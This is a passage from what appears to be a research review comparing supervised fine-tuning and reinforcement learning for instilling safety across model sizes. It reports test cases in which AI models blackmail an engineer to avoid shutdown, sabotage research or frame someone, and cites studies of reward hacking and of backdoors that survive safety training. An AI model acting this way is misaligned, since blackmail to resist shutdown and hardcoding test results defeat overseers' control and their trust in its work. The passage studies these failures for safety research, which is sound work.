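*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence for direct supervision. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

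| Training data for SFT | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the misbehaviour | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3 |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | about 1 |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19 |

Training on ten thousand examples of correct behaviour barely helped, though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the behaviour helped far more. In the advice dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This dataset looked least like the test but was the most efficient, with 3 million tokens against about 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas. The model trained on it did better on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour than models trained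 on the test-like dilemmas.

All of these runs used SFT, but their results differed so much that a comparison with another training method could depend on the dataset. An experimenter who compared GRPO with SFT on the first set of dilemmas might conclude that capable models need exploration, while one who used the advice dataset might conclude the reverse. The final rewriting step alone, in which a model revised each answer to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), accounted for the difference between 19% and about 1%.

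The researchers also tried choosing training examples with the preference model they used for RLHF, but this worked even less well than filtering with a prompted language model. They think the preference model was bad at judging proper conduct in such situations. Having a capable model therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward for every kind of safety problem.

Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most experiments because it let them test many datasets quickly. They report "similar effects" from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards, but give no figures comparing the two. If the effects were similar, the choice of prompts and standards mattered more in these models than whether the answers were on-policy. But the researchers don't regard SFT as a substitute for good reinforcement learning, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods change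 with scale.

### Whether supervised training survives reinforcement learning

Direct supervision does little for a large model if later training undoes it. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning would do so in a model of the smaller Claude Haiku class. They trained some copies on documents about Claude's constitution, then on ordinary or carefully written chat answers. They trained a baseline copy only on the ordinary chat answers. All copies then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The copies with the extra supervised training kept their advantage, and the baseline improved as well.

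OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result for a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well and another on documents in which they behave badly. A third copy skipped this step. All three then learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

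The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that their effects weakened during later training but persisted. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies still ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same on most tests, and neither fell below the untreated copy. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

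These results don't necessarily conflict, because either of two differences between the experiments could explain why one effect lasted and the other faded. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of conduct that its documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to unrelated problems. Anthropic's documents were also about Claude's own character, while OpenAI's were fictional scenarios about various AI systems. Neither experiment compared model sizes.

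The text a model was trained on earlier can also change what it learns from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. Two sizes of a commercial model that were pretrained on different text might therefore respond differently to the same SFT data, even if capacity had no effect.

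Supplied answers can also pass on unwanted traits. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing examples of an undesirable trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. If direct supervision produces most of a model's safety properties, it can also produce some of the faults, and on-policy training may help correct those that remain after filtering.

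### Teacher availability as a rival explanation

Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, as DeepSeek did with R1-Distill, and rely more on reinforcement learning for their most capable models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines the use of the first method for safety, with weaker models learning to reason about safety from a stronger teacher. Developers' use of different methods for small and large models does not necessarily support Haldar and colleagues' suggestion, because it does not show that they found only large models can benefit from exploration.

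But developers can usually find a stronger teacher for a small model, though not for the strongest model. This would produce the same pattern even if models of every size responded equally well to reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 figures that Thinking Machines Lab quotes show how much computing time a teacher can save. They leave out the computing needed to train the teacher, but a developer that already has one doesn't need to train it again.

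The Qwen3 distillation was also on-policy. A developer who chooses this method for a small model avoids the sparse feedback of reinforcement learning but still trains on-policy. Counting every distilled model as a success for direct supervision would therefore misclassify some of them.

Teacher availability explains training choices better in mathematics than in safety. Instructions alone usually won't let a model write correct solutions to problems it can't solve, but a model that complies with harmful requests is often able to refuse them, and a written rule can be enough to make it do so. The constitutional models rewrote their own answers to follow principles, and OpenAI's reasoning model wrote its own training answers while given the safety rules. For the advice dataset, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 write and revise the answers used to train it. The most capable model available isn't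 always the best safety teacher. Anthropic passed over Claude Opus 4 as the writer because it was more prone to the misbehaviour in question.

The largest models have a usable teacher for much of their safety training, and developers do train them with direct supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI add reinforcement learning afterwards, which suggests that they expect further benefits from it, such as reliability or better use of reasoning. It doesn't suggest that large models learn poorly from supplied answers.

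A model can also be trained on answers written by an earlier model. Google DeepMind calls the unwanted traits in its SFT-only Gemini models "hereditary", which suggests that previous Gemini models wrote some of the training answers. If those earlier models had been trained with reinforcement learning, SFT would pass on part of what they had learned from it. The close match between the SFT-only and commercial Gemini models would then show that a new model can skip reinforcement learning without losing much measured safety, but not that the Gemini family could have reached the same level without ever using it.

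Testing the second-largest model in a family could show whether capacity or the lack of a stronger teacher drives the choice of training method, because that model is large but still has a stronger teacher. A developer could train one copy on the largest model's safety answers and another with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, then repeat the comparison on a much smaller model. If capacity drives the choice, reinforcement learning should compare more favorably with supervised training on the second-largest model than on the small one. If teacher availability drives it, training on the supplied answers should remain better or cheaper for both.

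## What comparisons between small models can show about a crossover

Few researchers can afford to train one of the largest models twice to compare methods, so most of the evidence for a crossover comes from comparisons on models with a few billion parameters. These comparisons can be informative, but none includes enough model sizes to show that a crossover exists or where it occurs.

### A crossover at 2.9 billion parameters

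Let $L$ be the hybrid's lead over direct supervision in the experiment by Haldar and colleagues, averaged over the six divergences. It was −1.17 points at 1.5 billion parameters and +1.60 at 7 billion. A straight line between these two values, drawn against the logarithm of model size, reaches zero at

$$N^* = 1.5 \times \left(\frac{7}{1.5}\right)^{1.17/2.77} \approx 2.9 \text{ billion parameters}.$$

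The number is less exact than it looks. Drawing the line against plain parameter count gives 3.8 billion, and leaving latent separation out of the score gives about 1.9 billion. The more basic problem is that the line is drawn through only two averages. A line would fit them exactly even if both were noise, so the fit can't show how far the measurements scatter around the trend.

The estimated crossover varies widely across the six divergences. A separate line for each one reaches zero at 3.0 billion parameters for JS and 2.8 billion for reverse KL, the only two that change sign between the tested sizes. Three others reach zero outside that range, at 0.9 billion for KL, 1.3 billion for TV and 14 billion for Hellinger. The line for $\chi^2$ slopes the other way and reaches zero at 1.0 billion, so the hybrid would be the better choice below that size and the worse one above it.

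The hybrid's lead rose by an average of 2.77 points from the smaller model to the larger, with a standard error of 1.46 if the six changes are independent. With only six values, the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 6.5, which includes zero. Because the six pairs share models and data, this interval is probably too narrow. Haldar and colleagues don't estimate the crossover, and they describe their experiments as "only intended to validate the implications and feasibility of our framework".

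### Online training moved ahead between 0.5 and 1.5 billion

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes, using one software framework, OXRL. The models were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. SFT used the reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs generated by the models. The main online method, SGRPO, is a version of GRPO with four answers per prompt and no KL penalty. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

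| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

At 0.5 billion parameters, the best offline method was IPO with 34.5%, two points ahead of SGRPO. At 1.5 billion, SGRPO led SFT, the best offline method at that size, by 3.6 points. This crossover is in the direction Haldar and colleagues suggested, and Li attributes it to coverage, since the larger model writes enough correct solutions to learn from. But the same interpolation method puts it at about 0.7 billion parameters, a quarter of the size estimated above. The two experiments used the same model family but different tasks and rewards, so a developer can't use either number to decide at what size to switch methods.

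The lead at 1.5 billion parameters is fairly solid. Three SGRPO runs scored between 57.5% and 58.6%, and the SFT runs varied about as little. The deficit at 0.5 billion is much less certain. The test has 1,319 problems, so a difference between two scores near 33% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points if the two models' errors were independent. Li also tested the smallest models without worked examples in the prompt and the 1.5-billion-parameter models with eight, which could have affected the ranking.

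A bug in OXRL adds to the doubt. The software didn't pass each run's random seed to the component that orders the training data, so offline runs meant as repeats were identical copies. Li found and fixed the bug, then retrained the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, where DPO's score fell from 51.2% to 49.1%. At 3 billion, two correctly seeded DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not repeat the runs at 0.5 billion, where the whole deficit is only two points.

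SGRPO's lead also disappeared on harder problems. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another, and SGRPO came fourth. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. Similarly, in safety experiments, a lead against familiar attacks may not carry over to new ones. However, none of the models were trained on MATH, so the result doesn't show which method learns better from hard problems.

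The result also depends on which online method is used. GSPO, which computes its loss over whole answers instead of single tokens, reached only 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and CISPO collapsed to 5.2%. If either had been the only online method tested, offline training would have won at both sizes. Yet in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) chose a method also called CISPO, but with different clipping, for their best recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model.

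### The reversal at 7 billion was among offline methods

OXRL's better-known result is that SimPO was the worst of the offline methods up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where SFT came last. Li did not run online training at 3 or 7 billion parameters because it needed twice as many GPUs per run. The reversal shows that rankings can change with size, but it is not evidence about whether on-policy training overtakes direct supervision.

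Much of the reversal comes from formatting. Li's main score is strict and counts an answer only if it is in the prescribed format, while a more lenient score extracts a number from the output. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's strict score was 4.9 points above its lenient one, and SFT's was 3.9 points below. This puts their lenient scores at about 80.9% and 80.3%, so the gap shrinks from more than nine points to about 0.6.

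Formatting also explains the strange results of the 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, it scored 62.9% on the lenient measure and 10.7% on the strict one. A straight line between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models would have predicted a strict score of about 51%. Even interpolation between tested sizes can therefore be badly wrong, and the supposed crossover at 2.9 billion parameters falls between the same two sizes in the same model family.

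Li also changed the training procedure with size, updating every parameter in models of up to 3 billion parameters but using LoRA at 7 billion. To check whether this mattered, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and got similar scores, 18.4% and 18.0% for SFT and 6.9% both times for SimPO. But strict scores at that size mostly measured formatting, so the check could easily have missed an effect on learning. Li also used the same learning rate for both procedures, though LoRA often needs a higher one, which may partly explain why SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters.

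### What a fitted trend needs

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, describes what is needed to measure how alignment changes with model size. Canale models the alignment burden, the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target with a given method, as $B(N)=aN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is model size. Measuring it this way calls for at least five sizes spanning a factor of 100, all with the same data and recipe.

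Canale also gives a formula for the precision of a fitted slope. For $m$ sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over $R$ factors of ten, the 95% interval extends on each side by

$$\frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}, \qquad S_{xx} = \frac{(R\ln 10)^2\, m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical distance of a measurement from the line, and $t_{m-2}$ is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that grows as the number of sizes falls. With two sizes, $m-2$ is zero and the multiplier is undefined. The formula works for any quantity fitted against the logarithm of size, including the hybrid's lead, which rose by 1.8 points per unit of $\ln N$, or about 1.2 points per doubling. The last column shows how small $\sigma$ would have to be for us to distinguish such a slope from zero.

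| Number of sizes | Range | Interval on each side | Largest usable $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5B to 7B | undefined | none |
| 3 | 1.5B to 7B | $11.7\sigma$ | 0.15 points |
| 5 | factor of 100 | $0.87\sigma$ | 2.1 points |
| 7 | factor of 100 | $0.63\sigma$ | 2.8 points |

Adding only the 3-billion-parameter model to the experiment would barely help, because no realistic number of runs would reduce the scatter to 0.15 points. Testing five or seven sizes over a wide range would make the test feasible. Qwen2.5 models come in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

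Even seven sizes may not be enough. In a pilot on that family, Canale measured how much training it takes to correct sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view a user states. The estimated exponent was 0.89, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.27 after allowing for several tests, so the training needed could grow more slowly or faster than the model. It also seemed to rise sharply at 72 billion parameters, which looked like a reversal, but Canale had done only one run at that size. The rise disappeared after two more runs.

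Canale proves a result that might seem to help with extrapolation. Suppose a burden is a sum of power laws, $F(N)=\sum_r a_r N^{\alpha_r}$, with every $a_r$ positive. On a log-log plot, the slope of $F$ at any size is an average of the exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. The fastest-growing terms gain share as $N$ grows, so the slope can only rise. For $10N^{0.5}+N^{1.5}$, it rises from 0.59 at $N=1$ to 1.41 at $N=100$. A fit to small models therefore underestimates later growth.

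A trend towards exploration in small models doesn't necessarily understate exploration's advantage in large ones. The proof requires every term to be positive, and the difference between two methods includes a negative term. In an invented example, the error rate is $30N^{-0.5}$ per cent for GRPO and $20N^{-0.2}$ per cent for a direct method, with $N$ in billions of parameters. GRPO is 6.1 points worse at 1.5 billion and 2.2 points better at 7 billion. A straight line through those two results, plotted against $\log N$, predicts that GRPO will lead by 14.6 points at 70 billion, but the formulas give a lead of 5.0 points. The predicted lead is impossible because the direct method's entire error at that size is 8.6%.

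Now suppose that GRPO also causes reward hacking that grows with model size and adds $0.05N$ percentage points to its error. At 7 billion parameters this adds only 0.35 points, which an experiment would probably miss. But the direct method becomes better again near 100 billion parameters. A crossover between two small models therefore doesn't rule out a second one at a larger size.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a similar problem with real data. They compared two positions for the normalization layers in a transformer, using at least 128 training runs per design and size. They fitted each design's loss at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked the prediction at 134 million. Pre-norm, which normalizes before each sublayer, did better over the tested range. A fit that allowed each design its own lowest achievable loss predicted that post-norm, which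 normalizes after each sublayer, would eventually overtake pre-norm, while a fit that gave both designs the same lowest loss predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. The two fits were about equally accurate at the held-out size, so the predicted crossover depended on an assumption that the researchers couldn't test with their data.

### A safety effect that changed sign at 70 billion

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives an example where results on small models would have misled a developer. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways. One group learned reward hacking, such as writing code that contains the expected test results instead of computing them. Each model answered new prompts, for example by revising a draft or choosing the most confident of several attempts, and was then trained on those answers. This is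 direct supervision on self-written text, because the answers were fixed before training.

In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, this training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs and lowered it by about nine percentage points on average across all runs. At 70 billion parameters, it reduced reward hacking in none of ten runs and raised it by 23 points on average. If each run had a 58% chance of improving, the chance of seeing no improvement in ten runs would be about 2 in 10,000.

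However, the ten runs came from only two models, with one seed each, so they are far from ten independent tests. The 70-billion-parameter models also trained on the reward-hacking data for 20 epochs instead of three, at half the learning rate used for the smaller models. Either change could have contributed to the reversal.

The larger models also wrote their own training answers, so the model writing the answers got larger along with the model being trained. In a separate test, Africa and Mani replaced half of an 8-billion-parameter model's training answers with answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The average reduction in reward hacking fell from 24.9% to 2.4%. Using a larger model to write the answers could therefore explain the loss of the benefit, but not the large increase.

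The same training made safety worse in some respects but reduced emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow fine-tuning) in 61% of the smaller models' runs and in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters. An average over different kinds of misbehaviour would have partly hidden both changes.

### Other things that change with size

Small models are harder to tune. When Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could not recover the relationship between size and loss from 16 settings per size, and needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

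Their experiments covered pretraining, but the same problem could produce a false crossover in safety training. A hybrid method has more settings than the direct method, such as group size and the weight of the on-policy term. If poor settings hurt small models more, an untuned hybrid could lose to the direct method at 1.5 billion parameters and beat it at 7 billion, even if both models can explore equally well. Haldar and colleagues list a single learning rate for both sizes.

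The best settings can also change as training grows. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained game-playing agents and found that the best batch size grew with computing power, as $C^{0.39}$ in one game and $C^{0.26}$ in another. With a hundred times as much compute, the best batch was about six times as large in the first game and three times as large in the second. Using the same settings for both model sizes may therefore favour one of them.

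Methods also differ in how much compute they use. SGRPO cost 46 times as much as the offline methods at 0.5 billion parameters and took about six times as long as SFT at 1.5 billion. Khatri and colleagues show why the budget matters. For a fixed model and dataset, they describe the gain from reinforcement learning by

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $R_C$ is the score after compute $C$, and $A$ is the highest score the method can reach. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000, so extrapolation can work well when only the amount of training changes.

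But the curves for two methods can cross. Let $B=1$ for both, and suppose that the first method can gain at most 30 points and gets halfway after 1 unit of compute, while the second can gain at most 40 and gets halfway after 3. Their gains are equal at 5 units. If an experimenter trains a small model with 3 units and a large one with 10, the first method does better on the small model and the second does better on the large one, even though both models respond to training in the same way.

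Comparisons across model sizes are also harder to interpret when scores are near their limits. Suppose two methods leave attack success rates of 20% and 10% on a small model, and 2% and 1% on a large one. The gap shrinks from ten points to one, but the better method still has half as many failures as the other. Whether this counts as a size effect depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. A crossover in a single score is more robust, because no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can change which method is better. But near zero, it is harder to tell which method is better. With 500 test prompts, rates of 2% and 1% mean ten failures against five, and a difference that small can easily arise by chance.

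The comparison also depends on where each model starts, as it did for self-distillation. Canale found that correcting false answers became relatively easier in larger models, which began closer to the target of at most 10% false answers. When the target was to halve each model's own starting rate, the estimated exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the advantage of larger models was no longer clear.

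Models in one family can differ in more than size. Canale notes that the Qwen2.5 models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings. The Pythia family allows a cleaner comparison because its models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same order. Repeating an experiment on a second family helps, but only if the result doesn't depend on a single model. When Canale repeated the experiment on Qwen3, the exponent for correcting risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, was 0.30 with all five sizes and 0.85 without the smallest.

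Finally, an attack of fixed strength may expose a smaller share of a stronger model's failures, just as a fixed judge may miss more of a stronger policy's errors. If old attacks rarely work on a large model after either kind of training, the two methods will look equally safe whether or not they are. Canale recommends using both a fixed attacker and one that is scaled up with the target model, and attributing the difference between the two trends to the attacker.

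The strength of the attack used in training can change the result. Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia models trained to resist attacks on a spam filter. After training against GCG, the attack success rate fell to 10% for all eight model sizes. After training against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens, none of the models reached that target when tested against GCG.

### What small models can settle

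A small experiment can refute a universal claim without any extrapolation. SGRPO's result at 1.5 billion parameters refutes the claim that models of this size always do better with direct supervision. Experiments on small models can also prove that a failure is possible. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, in models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Safety training that never included the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Ordinary safety training therefore can't be assumed to remove backdoors, though this result doesn't show how often they survive in larger models.

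Failing to find a difference between methods proves less than finding one. Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 of its variants, using five runs of each. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. This is a good reason to doubt that the variants reliably improve on DPO, but it doesn't show that they are all equivalent, since the best one, ORPO, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%.

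Small models are especially useful for testing mechanisms because it is more practical to change one thing at a time. For example, Clay and colleagues varied how often a model already wrote the desired answer. Africa and Mani trained models on their own most likely answer, without choosing among several. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, so the benefit didn't require choosing among answers.

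Once a mechanism is known, a developer can check whether a large model meets its conditions before training it. If exploration depends on having both safe and unsafe answers in a group, the developer can sample eight answers to each training prompt and count the prompts that produce both. This takes far less compute than a full comparison of GRPO with SFT. It can show when plain GRPO has almost nothing to learn from, though it can't by itself predict which method will work better.

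Rankings on small models also have some predictive value. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 pretraining datasets and found that rankings at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. If alignment methods were equally predictable, developers could reasonably use small experiments to discard weak candidates. But in a crossover, the method that does better on small models does worse on larger ones, so developers would still need to compare the remaining candidates at the size they intend to use.
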